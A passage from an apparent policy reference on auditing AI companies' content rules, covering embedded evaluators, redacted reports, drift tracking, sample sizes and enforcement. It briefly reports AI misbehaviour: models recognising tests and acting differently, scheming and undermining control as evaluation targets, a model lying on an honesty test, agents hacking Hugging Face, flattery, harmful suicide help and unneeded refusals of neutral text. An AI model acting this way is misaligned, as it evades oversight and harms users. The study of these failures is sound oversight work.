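These agreements disappointed people who had taken Altman's promise literally. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees. None of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI replied that evaluators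 can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

| Evaluator | Access | Payment | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Workspace, internal tools and data, interviews with staff | None; free use of models | Anthropic can remove non-public information | No veto over conclusions; METR can disclose that Anthropic made redactions |
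| Accenture at Anthropic | Intended to be comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays | No agreed standard | No agreed standard |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A few models, selected tests and past transcripts for six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing | OpenAI can request removal of non-public information | Results on released models only |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records for four months; listed employees | Unclear | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; information from employees needs confirmation or independent evidence |

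METR's access at Anthropic looks close to AAL-2 under Brundage and colleagues' definitions, although METR's first report dealt with a narrow question. Transluce's pilot is probably nearer AAL-1, because OpenAI selects much of what Transluce will see.

Refusing payment removes one source of pressure on an evaluator, but METR and Transluce still need access to do their work, and a company that disliked their findings could decline to invite them back. X could likewise change auditors after a critical report, but European law at least obliged it to hire another.

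### What METR couldn't publish

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic appeared on 5 November 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

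METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate was uncertain enough that METR would not have been surprised by a speedup of about 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent.

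METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" from the public version. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers advance faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

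Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. Details of how it trains models would be valuable to competitors, and a report about dangerous acceleration should not add to it. Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgment on the most important points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but accepted them as necessary for getting the report. He also suggested that Congress ask for the full version.

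Disclosing the redactions was valuable. METR had negotiated the right to say whether its findings depended on hidden evidence, whereas readers of PwC's redacted assessments of Facebook could not tell how much the missing passages mattered.

The work also tested Anthropic's own account. The company has an early warning threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing (November 2026) that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The timing suggests METR's review had some influence,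 but Anthropic may have been reaching the same view already.

Anthropic would have a weaker case for redacting this much of a report on content rules, because an internal instruction on how Claude should answer a suicidal user would hardly help a rival build more capable models. Some secrecy would still be reasonable, since knowing a filter's exact threshold can help people get around it, and users' conversations are private.

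### Do the evaluators look at content rules?

Evaluators with access like an employee's could find drift that nobody outside can see. An evaluator who could search Meta's internal documents in early 2025 might have found the standards that let chatbots hold romantic conversations with children. One embedded at OpenAI that April might have heard from the testers who felt the flattering GPT-4o update was slightly off. But under Apollo's current terms, a tester who was not on the approved list could not have discussed that concern with the evaluator in any depth without OpenAI's knowledge.

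The evaluators have mostly gone in to look for something else.

| Assessment | Main subject | Everyday content rules covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests of GPT-5 | Autonomy, scheming, laboratory planning, hacking | None among the areas OpenAI names |
| METR's risk report of early 2026 | Capabilities of internal models and how companies use and monitor them | No |
| METR at Anthropic | The effect of AI on the speed of research | No |
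| SecureBio at Anthropic | Probably biological risks, its speciality | No sign of it |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Weaknesses, alignment and safeguards | Possibly, if the safeguards include content filters |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Attempts by models to undermine control | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | No sign of it |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour during training, and the monitors meant to catch it | No |
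| Transluce at OpenAI | Tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Only where manipulation affects ordinary conversations |
| Transluce's mental health study | Suicidal thoughts, psychosis and mania | Yes, on self-harm and delusions |

None of these assessments has sexual content, hate speech, political answers or minors as its stated subject, although teenagers' safety is central to the lawsuits against OpenAI.

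This choice makes sense partly because a model that escaped its developer's control could do enormous damage, and few people are qualified to look for the signs. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a company is still training the model or using it internally. A chatbot's answers about politics or sex, by contrast, mostly cause harm after release, when anyone can test them, as the Oversight Board did with political requests.

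Outsiders can't read a company's internal rules or study real conversations, so they often can't tell whether the company intended a change. An evaluator with the right access could compare the published policy with the instructions that reviewers use, which would take far less time than investigating whether a model is scheming.

Content rules are in one respect also easier to audit than the risk of losing control over AI. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that it is premature to talk of "auditing" that risk. Companies don't make standardised claims about it, and researchers have no settled methods for measuring it. Parts of the published content rules are vague too, but a rule such as "do not encourage self-harm" is definite enough for an auditor to test.

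### Transluce's study of mental health

Transluce did look closely at everyday conversations, in a study from August 2026. According to Axios' *Study*, Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. Each conversation had several turns, the setting in which GPT-4o had proved weaker. Transluce tested dozens of models on 14 behaviours related to mental health.

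Simulated users are only useful if they talk like real ones, so OpenAI and Anthropic scanned their users' chats from a set period and sent Transluce anonymised patterns, which it used to make its simulated users more realistic. Sharing only patterns, and not the conversations themselves, protected users' privacy, but Transluce had to rely on the companies' summaries of what people write. Transluce also worked directly with Google.

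The newer models were far less likely than their predecessors to explicitly encourage suicide or reinforce delusions, which are the most obvious dangers. Transluce tested old and new models in the same study, so the results are easier to compare than the scores in many system cards.

Most models still failed in a less obvious way: they were too willing to help with tasks such as writing a farewell note or a creative piece about suicide, even when the person's distress should have been apparent from the conversation. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting that".

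Models increasingly combined helpful and harmful behaviour in the same answer. A model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the harmful material anyway. Older models more often supplied it with no warning, so this is an improvement, but possibly a small one for the user.

The finding also makes counts of referrals to crisis services less informative, including the counts California will require and the one OpenAI cited in the Raine case. An answer that contains both a hotline number and harmful material would count as a referral.

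A stricter rule would also cause problems, because novelists write about suicide and bereaved people may want help putting their grief into words. The study suggests a need for better judgment about context, which is harder for a company to train than refusal.

Simulated conversations also can't show how often these failures happen in real life or how much harm they cause. Transluce was looking for weaknesses, and even a simulated user that follows realistic patterns may react differently from a person in crisis.

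None of the three companies named a change it had made to a model or a rule because of the study. OpenAI said the report "shows encouraging progress" and that it had more work under way. Anthropic said such reports gave "important insights into where our safeguards hold up and where they can improve", and described safeguards it already had. Google said its chatbot Gemini continued to improve. The companies may have made changes without announcing them, but so far there is no public sign that the study has led them to close the gap it documented.

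The improvement between older and newer models isn't evidence of the study's influence either, because the companies had trained those models before Transluce published its results. Lawsuits, press coverage and the companies' own research are more likely causes.

Transluce plans to release its testing tools by the end of 2026, which would let others check whether later models still make the same mistakes. It hopes to adapt the method to other subjects, possibly including eating disorders, harmful manipulation and political persuasion. Its staff embedded at OpenAI are currently doing different work, in a six-week pilot that does not cover mental health.

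## How can drift be measured between audits?

A company can rewrite a rule or replace a model in the months between yearly audits. Outsiders can detect many of these changes by saving copies of the published rules and by sending a model the same test conversations after every update. Both methods cost far less than an audit, but detecting a change in how often a rare failure occurs takes many more test conversations than most testers run.

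### Comparing versions of the text

A program can track a written rule by downloading the page at fixed times, saving each copy with its date and marking every line that changed. Open Terms Archive, a project that does this for online services, has checked 56 documents from 12 AI providers twice a day since November 2025. Its earlier collection, *Generative AI Contrib*, covered 48 services from September 2023 to December 2025. Some companies also keep their own archives, but an independent copy is safer because a company could alter an old page without telling anyone.

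Independent copies are most useful when a company gives no notice of a policy change. *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (Open Terms Archive, 2026) looked at selected changes on four social media platforms in late 2025. YouTube removed colloidal silver, a quack remedy, from its list of harmful substances without telling users in advance. Facebook gave no warning of a new rule allowing it to remove accounts for interacting with banned content. TikTok, by contrast, announced its new community guidelines a month ahead. The study is preliminary and its examples are hand-picked, so it can't show how common unannounced changes are.

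Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 with the one that took effect on 12 November 2026. The old policy let Anthropic suspend users if it learned they had broken the rules, while the new one requires only a suspicion that they may have. Anthropic also dropped a ban on "personalized vote or campaign targeting based on individual profiles or data" and added one on building networks of fake sites to influence search results and chatbot answers.

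A comparison like this shows how the policy's wording changed, but it can't show whether Anthropic's practice changed. Anthropic may have started to punish people on weaker evidence, or it may have begun to describe honestly what it already did. A rule can also survive when a sentence stating it is deleted. Anthropic reorganised much of the document, so a reader has to check whether a broader ban elsewhere still covers some kinds of voter targeting.

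The Midas Project, a watchdog group, adds this kind of analysis in Watchtower, its tracker of AI companies' safety policies. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes several cases from the tracker. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to pause development if it could not meet its safety thresholds. Its chief scientist said it could not make such commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

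The Midas Project could find another problem only by comparing an xAI rule with a model's test results, because the rule itself had not changed. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that had lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI replied that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

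Watchtower mostly covers catastrophic risks, and the Midas Project openly campaigns for stricter rules. Individual writers such as Rijo and Mowshowitz do much of the equivalent work on usage policies and model specifications. None of them can compare rules that a company keeps internal, as Meta did with its chatbot standards.

### Repeating the same conversations

To detect a change in behaviour, a tester writes a fixed set of conversations, ties each one to a published rule and describes in advance what would break that rule. The tester runs the set several times, because a model can answer the same question differently, and saves every reply. The tester then runs the set again after each announced update, and on a regular schedule in case the company updates the model without announcing it.

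Testers should keep some of the conversations hidden. If a new model improves greatly on the published conversations but not on the hidden ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published ones or similar ones. The hidden conversations don't stay fully secret, because every request passes through the company's servers, so testers have to replace some of them each round.

Test conversations also need several turns. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had an AI model play 30 types of user with mental health problems and talk to nine chatbots, three times for each pairing. The conversations had a median of eight turns. The chatbots' replies tended to become more worrying as a conversation went on, especially with users who showed signs of mania or psychosis, and a test that stopped after the first reply would have missed this.

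Long conversations are hard to repeat exactly. If a new model answers the first message differently, a scripted second message may no longer make sense. A model that plays the user can adapt its messages, but then no two runs are the same, and the tester has to compare averages over many conversations. That model must also stay the same from one round of testing to the next, because a change in it could look like a change in the chatbot.

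Tests in one language can miss drift in another. When Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to repeat encyclopedia pages, it refused at nearly the same rate in English and Chinese, but the subjects it refused most often were different in each language.

Most researchers test models through the developer interface, which lets a program send thousands of requests but leaves out the app's extra instructions, filters and memory. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026), a test of how chatbots respond to suicidal users, evaluates only the text returned through this interface, so it would miss a pop-up with a crisis number or a referral to a human.

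Testing both the app and the developer interface can also help to locate a change. If the app starts refusing a request that the model still answers through the developer interface, the company has probably changed a filter or the app's instructions. This comparison is the closest an outsider can get to observing enforcement drift directly, but it isn't proof, because the app may run a different version of the model.

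### Following refusals over time

In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of sensitive questions it answered had fallen from 21 to 5 percent. Their study made the problem widely known, but it covered only two dates.

*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that runs the same tests every two weeks. It asks each model to repeat text from 3,121 Wikipedia pages on 421 subjects, from gun policy to censorship in China, and counts the refusals. It uses the same version of each page every time. Wikipedia is neutral in tone and rarely breaks a content rule, so a refusal suggests that the model treats the subject itself as sensitive.

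In September 2025 GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 percent of the pages and GPT-5 refused 1.2 percent. Dai and colleagues connect the difference to OpenAI's announcement that GPT-5 would refuse less. But the length of the text was a stated reason for about 70 percent of GPT-4.1's refusals and 5 percent of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, both rates would have been a little over 1 percent. Dai and colleagues doubt the stated reason, because GPT-4.1 repeated hundreds of longer pages, so content may still explain part of the difference.

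The system also detected shifts that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 percent, while GPT-5's did not rise. In early September, GPT-5's refusals of pages on abortion rose from zero to 20 percent. These large percentage changes involve very few pages. The abortion figure represents two pages, and the Israel figure probably about four.

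Dai and colleagues then ran more tests, as anyone should after such an alarm. GPT-4.1's refusals on abortion had also risen, so they sent it the page "Abortion" another 100 times. It refused openly 88 times and failed to repeat the text the other 12 times. It never refused a page about skilled workers. It refused a page on anti-abortion movements 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular tests. The extra runs make a real change likely, but they don't show its cause. Texas legislators were passing a bill on abortion pills that week, and Dai and colleagues say they can only speculate about a connection.

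This kind of monitoring inevitably produces false alarms. Dai and colleagues follow 52 subject categories. If each had a 5 percent chance of appearing to change when it had not, there would be two or three false alarms per round on average.

### How many conversations are enough?

The number of conversations a tester needs depends on how common violations are and how small a change matters. For two separate random samples of equal size, the usual approximation is:

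n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here n is the number of conversations in each period, and p₁ and p₂ are the violation rates before and after the change. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the tester an 80 percent chance of noticing a real change.

If the violation rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percent, the part in square brackets is 0.002995 and the squared difference between the rates is 0.000001. Dividing the first by the second gives 2,995, and multiplying that by 7.84 gives about 23,500 conversations in each period.

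| Change | Conversations needed per period |
|---|---|
| A filter blocks 75 percent of banned requests instead of 95 | About 50 |
| Violations rise from 1 to 2 percent | About 2,300 |
| Compliance with a specification falls from 89 to 87 percent | About 4,100 |
| Violations rise from 0.1 to 0.2 percent | About 23,500 |

The first row resembles the hypothetical image generator at the start of this reference, so the researcher's 200 requests in that example were more than enough. The third row is the difference between GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking on OpenAI's own test, which had 596 prompts. Using the same prompts for both models reduces the number of prompts needed somewhat, but probably not to 596.

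A doubling from 0.1 to 0.2 percent may sound too small to bother with. Across 10 million conversations, it means 10,000 more violations.

If a yearly auditor reads 300 conversations and finds no violations, the true rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate a sample of 300 would contain no violations about 5 percent of the time (0.99 multiplied by itself 300 times is 0.049). An audit that size would find no violations 74 percent of the time if the rate were 0.1 percent, and 55 percent of the time if it were 0.2 percent. If the rate doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 percent between two audits, there would be about a 40 percent chance that both found nothing. The auditor could honestly report a clean result each time, but should also report that the sample can't rule out a rate of 1 percent.

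One reviewer can't read 23,500 conversations every month, because at two minutes each they would take almost 20 working weeks. An automated grader can do the first pass, but its mistakes may outnumber the violations. If it wrongly flags 0.5 percent of acceptable conversations, there will be about 117 false alarms alongside 24 real violations. People would then have to read everything it flags, plus a sample of what it passes.

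A fixed set of difficult prompts avoids much of this work. Models fail on hard cases far more often than in ordinary use, so a few hundred prompts can reveal a large change. But the results don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use. Running 300 prompts 78 times each would produce 23,400 conversations but cover only 300 situations.

### Testing models against their makers' rules

Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *SpecEval*, tested 16 models from six companies against rules that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had published. They split the documents into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write 20 test prompts for each. For their main result, they had each company's model grade its own replies, arguing that a model should at least satisfy its maker's rules when graded by its maker's model. Anthropic's model complied 82 percent of the time, OpenAI's 76 percent and Google's 64 percent.

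Each company was tested against a different set of rules, so these scores don't show which company follows its own rules best. Google's rules came from Sparrow, a 2022 research chatbot, and Chan notes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that it is unclear whether they still apply to Google's models. Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad replies, so the failure rates are probably higher than in everyday use.

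Guo and Wolfe took more care over the grading in OpenAI's own test. A researcher checked each prompt and its scoring guide, and the automated grader scored every reply five times on a scale of 1 to 7. A reply passed if its median score was at least 6. But they tested old models against the current Model Spec, which OpenAI had revised since it trained some of them. They acknowledge that this explains part of the improvement in newer models. If a company rewrote a rule to match what its latest model already did, the score would rise without any change in behaviour. Scoring each model against both the old and the new text would show whether this had happened.

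Vague or conflicting rules make any such score less certain. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as fairness and profit, and gave them to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. The models differed sharply in over 70,000 cases, with some favouring a value and others opposing it.

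Zhang and colleagues then checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec. The requests that divided the models most were 5 to 13 times as likely to lead all five to break the Spec. The Spec itself often seemed to be the problem, since assuming that a user has good intentions may break a safety rule, and refusing may break the rule about assuming good intentions. Several of the researchers were connected to Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, but the team could run this test because OpenAI had published a detailed Spec.

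### Unclear rules and changing graders

Graders disagree about unclear rules too. When Zhang and colleagues had three AI models from different companies judge whether replies followed the Model Spec, the models' agreement was 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In SpecEval, graders marked models down for explaining how to perform CPR in an emergency, because OpenAI's rule called for disclaimers and generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues think the rule was badly worded, since CPR could save the person's life.

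The best remedy so far is to ask narrower questions. Belli and colleagues worked with clinicians to replace a general judgment of safety with up to 35 short questions, most of them yes or no. Clinicians using this method had an agreement score of 0.77, and the automated grader agreed with them at least as well. The questions cover only suicide risk, where clinicians have established practices, and similar questions would be harder to write for political balance. Companies could help by publishing worked examples with their rules and correcting any rule that graders keep interpreting differently.

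Graders also change when their developers update or retire them. Suppose a chatbot scores 90 percent in January and 85 percent in June, but the tester switched graders between the two tests. The tester should have the new grader score January's saved replies as well. If they also get 85 percent, the new grader is stricter and the chatbot may not have changed. An open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep, makes a more stable grader than one that a company can withdraw. The tester can also check a grader against replies that people have already judged.

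Companies may respond to this kind of testing by making their rules vaguer. Chan warns that pressure to show high compliance could lead them to drop any promise they expect to break. Tracking changes to the policy text would at least reveal such deletions.

### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Those models are now old, and newer ones are probably better at recognising tests. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily change its answers, but testers can't rule that out.

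Testers can make their conversations more realistic by adding spelling mistakes, irrelevant details and changes of subject. At first, Belli and colleagues' simulated users wrote several tidy paragraphs and thanked the chatbot profusely, so the researchers told them to write more like real people and to leave when they got frustrated. Transluce used patterns from real chats for the same purpose. Chan suggests monitoring models after release, which avoids the problem because real users' conversations are not tests.

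Weilnhammer and colleagues also point out that fixed test questions become less useful as developers tune their models, deliberately or not, to score well on them. A tester can keep a core of unchanged questions, replace some of the others each time, and score the same model on the old and new versions to see how much harder or easier the new one is.

### Private chats and terms of service

Only the company can draw a random sample of its users' conversations, and people tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read. Chan proposes that developers regularly publish how well their released models follow the rules, in a way that protects users' privacy. For example, a company could apply an outside auditor's definitions to conversations on its own servers and publish only the totals, while the auditor checks the method on conversations that volunteers share. Volunteers are not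 typical users, so their conversations can't show how often the model follows the rules overall.

A company can treat researchers who test its chatbot from outside as rule-breakers. In 2024, OpenAI's terms banned people from automatically extracting its models' output. A researcher who sends hundreds of requests about suicide methods looks much like a user in danger or a user with bad intentions, and Anthropic can now suspend an account on suspicion alone. X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023 over how it collected data for its research. A judge dismissed the case the following year, but a smaller group might not have been able to afford the defence.

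In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed that companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and report flaws responsibly. Companies would also promise not to close those people's accounts, and independent reviewers or an appeals process would decide who qualifies for this second protection. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

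Companies reasonably worry that criminals would claim to be researchers. The proposal addresses this by protecting only conduct that follows set rules. It would not, for example, protect someone who published a working method for making a weapon.

Approving researchers in advance can also distort the test. Anthropic adjusts safeguards for some security professionals and biologists, and a tester with adjusted safeguards no longer sees what the public sees. Protection for good-faith testing therefore has to cover ordinary accounts, including ones the company can't identify beforehand.

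A company can withdraw a voluntary promise, so a law would protect researchers better. In 2022, the US Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people under the federal hacking law for good-faith security research. That policy does not prevent a company from suing a researcher or closing their account, and a test of a chatbot's political answers may not count as security research.

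## What would make a company correct what is found?

Repeated tests can show that a chatbot breaks its maker's rules more often than it used to, but the company is free to ignore the results. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, warning that outside evaluators "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list of tools includes channels for telling outsiders about failed checks and an obligation to fix what the evaluators find.

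Pielemeier (2026), in *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches*, compares four open letters from 2026 that call for stronger oversight. One came from AI company employees, one from evaluators, and one from academics and campaigners mostly from outside the West. The fourth, *Trust Needs Evidence*, came in October from researchers at two American think tanks, the Brookings Institution and the Council on Foreign Relations. Its 141 signatories include company staff and government representatives, and it calls for shared standards so that results are comparable between countries. All four letters support independent oversight, but few people signed more than one, and Pielemeier sees a serious lack of coordination.

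Separately, the Oversight Board addressed an open letter to AI companies on 1 October. According to Sina Finance (2026), the Board told them that any overseer needs a diverse membership, can't work in isolation and must be independent of the companies it oversees.

Whether a company corrects a problem depends on the qualities of the overseer and on the procedure that follows a finding. The company can agree to that procedure before it knows which findings it will dislike. The title of Nossel's essay, *Tying Tech to the Mast*, alludes to Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore his later orders.

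### Notice before a rule changes

A company can publish a planned change before it takes effect, mark every difference from the old text and give a reason for each. OpenAI and Anthropic already give about a month's notice of new usage policies, but nothing obliges them to continue. A binding duty to publish and explain changes in advance would partly meet Yoshino and Lemos's demand for standards that a company can't change for convenience, because the company would have to defend each change in public.

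Since 1946, American federal agencies have usually published proposed rules, invited comments and explained the final versions. A court can strike down a rule if the agency's explanation is inadequate.

A month is too long to wait when users are in danger. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update within three days, and few people would have wanted it to hold a consultation first. Federal agencies can skip the notice if they have good cause. A company could have a similar exception that lets it act at once, provided it publishes its reasons within a week and lets the overseer review the change afterwards. A company might start calling every change urgent, so it should also publish how often it uses the exception.

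A company can't give notice of changes in behaviour that nobody decided on. For those, it could run the same test on the old and new models with each release and publish the results.

### An answer by a deadline

Meta must reply to the Oversight Board's recommendations within 60 days, and European law gives platforms a month to respond to an audit. Yoshino and Lemos want AI companies to respond publicly to an overseer's advice as well as to its binding decisions.

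But a company can reply to a finding without correcting the problem. Meta met its deadline on the human rights study by answering "Assessing Feasibility", and Bell reported in September 2026 that the Board still found the company's deepfake rules inadequate. A stricter duty would require the company either to accept the finding and name a date for the fix, or to reject it and explain why. It could ask for more time once. If it rejected the finding or missed its own date, its directors would have to vote on the matter and publish the result.

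In Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*, a founding member of the Oversight Board suggests involving investors too. The Board would present its annual report to Meta's directors, and shareholders would receive it before their annual meeting. The article cites a study of 52 listed American companies in which those with formal accountability for risks to society had steadier share prices. This is weak evidence that accountability steadies prices, because good management may explain both.

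Investors may also lack the votes to force a correction. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, but its founders keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, according to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*. If the founders vote together, the other shareholders cannot outvote them.

### A power to suspend a change

An overseer with this power could order a company to keep an old rule, or return to an earlier version of a model, while the overseer examined the change. Yoshino, Lemos and the founding member all want an AI overseer to be able to make binding decisions. The closest precedent at an AI company is OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which in 2024 gained the power to stop a release. heise online's *OpenAI founds independent body* called the committee "(almost) independent", and its members were OpenAI's own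 directors.

Formal power over a company may not hold up in a real conflict. OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure, and four days later he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker asks who at Anthropic could say no in a similar dispute.

Suspending a rule for 30 days is a much smaller step than firing a chief executive, so employees would have less reason to revolt. Still, a contract that a court could enforce would strengthen the overseer's position.

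A suspension could also do damage. If a new model fixes a security flaw, restoring the old one brings back the flaw. The overseer should therefore suspend only the particular instruction or filter where it can. It should do so only on subjects where a mistake could cause serious harm, and give its reasons in writing. It would also need to be willing to suspend a rule that had become too strict.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

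X replaced a critical auditor after one year, which European law allowed. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and assign an auditor to each job. An auditor that gave a company a failing result would then depend on the clearinghouse, not the company, for its next assignment.

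The memo cites car crash tests and financial audits as precedents. Financial audits are only a partial precedent. An independent board supervises the firms that audit listed American companies, but each company still picks and pays its own auditor. Credit ratings are a more discouraging example. Companies that issued securities paid for the ratings, and this conflict of interest damaged trust in the rating agencies during the 2008 financial crisis. The US Senate voted in 2010 to have a public board assign the agencies, but Congress reduced the plan to a study, and the assignment system never took effect.

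In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed an industry-funded standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy responded in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* that no industry money should go into defining "safe" and "tested". They would have AI companies pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work do the evaluations.

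The Federation of American Scientists' fee is optional, so a company that expects a bad result could stay out. Hassabis's plan would also start as a voluntary scheme, but it deals with this problem by later becoming a condition for releasing a model in the United States. However, it would test for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities, not for drift in content rules.

Companies currently have a lot of say in how they are scrutinized. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the White House accord lets them define the scope and scale of their oversight. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach to outside evaluation will produce meaningful oversight.

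Skilled evaluators are also scarce, and Nguyen and colleagues note that AI companies employ more and more of them. The shortage should matter less for content rules. Checking a self-harm rule takes clinicians and careful testers, who are far more common than people who can tell whether a model is scheming.

### Money that a company can't take back

Meta's irrevocable trust protects the money the company has already paid but does not guarantee next year's budget, and the Oversight Board's funding is uncertain after 2028. Nguyen and colleagues would put multiyear funding and access to models in a single agreement so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. The founding member prefers an industry-wide fund, similar to those that have paid for wider internet access, because no single company could then cut off the overseer's funding.

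Funding the overseer further in advance would also help. If a company paid each January for the overseer's budget five years ahead, any cut it made after an unpopular ruling would not take effect for five years.

Publicly funded oversight isn't automatically safer. Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* describes the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, which reviews American counterterrorism programmes. Only its chair works full time, and vacancies have often stopped the five-member board from operating. At the end of 2023 it had 25 staff, one of them a technologist.

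A body with guaranteed funding might become slow or timid, since it gets paid however well it works. Fixed terms for its members would help, as would publishing how many cases it takes and how long each one lasts.

### A right to publish

A company can easily ignore an overseer's private warning. The AI Evaluator Forum wants evaluators to have the right to publish their findings, and METR used such a right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted most of its best evidence. Nguyen and colleagues propose three tiers of disclosure: public ratings, findings confidential to the company, and classified details.

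For content rules, the confidential tier can be limited to users' conversations, exact filter settings and any prompts that still get around the filters. The evaluator could list each redaction with a reason and an expiry date.

Some employees will speak less freely if their words might end up in a report, and private interviews only partly solve this. But publication lets other companies learn from what is found. Slabe (2026), in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm*, recounts that after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed its own test runs and found three intrusions it had missed.

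### A second test after the fix

Nguyen and colleagues would rather certify a system of continuous monitoring than a single result, because models change between measurements. An evaluator can apply the same idea to one finding with a retest that repeats the original conversations, adds new ones the company hasn't seen, and runs them all again after the next model update. Reuters did a simple version of this with Grok and found that X's fix was incomplete.

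The test should also contain harmless requests, so that a company can't pass by making its chatbot refuse everything. The evaluator and the company may still disagree about what counts as passing, so they should agree on a pass mark before the work starts. The Oversight Board often sets its criteria in advance, but Meta has marked recommendations "complete" without meeting those criteria, so only the evaluator should be able to close the finding.

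### Penalties

Rubio-Licht argues that a company that fails an evaluation should have to fix the model or not release it. Slabe goes further and proposes a new corporate crime for preventable harm by AI agents, although that would not cover most drift in content rules.

If a company risks a heavy fine for every failure it records, it has a reason to run fewer tests. Penalties should therefore be higher for delay and concealment than for the failure itself. If a company found a gap, reported it and fixed it by the deadline, it would pay little or nothing. If it missed the deadline, it would pay for each day until it passed a second test.

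A Dutch court used a daily penalty of €100,000 against xAI. That comes to €36.5 million a year, which a large company might decide to pay, so the amount should depend on the company's revenue.

### Which laws reach content rules

A company can agree to most of these features by contract, but only a law can impose them on a company that refuses. The laws and bills of late 2026 mostly deal with other dangers.

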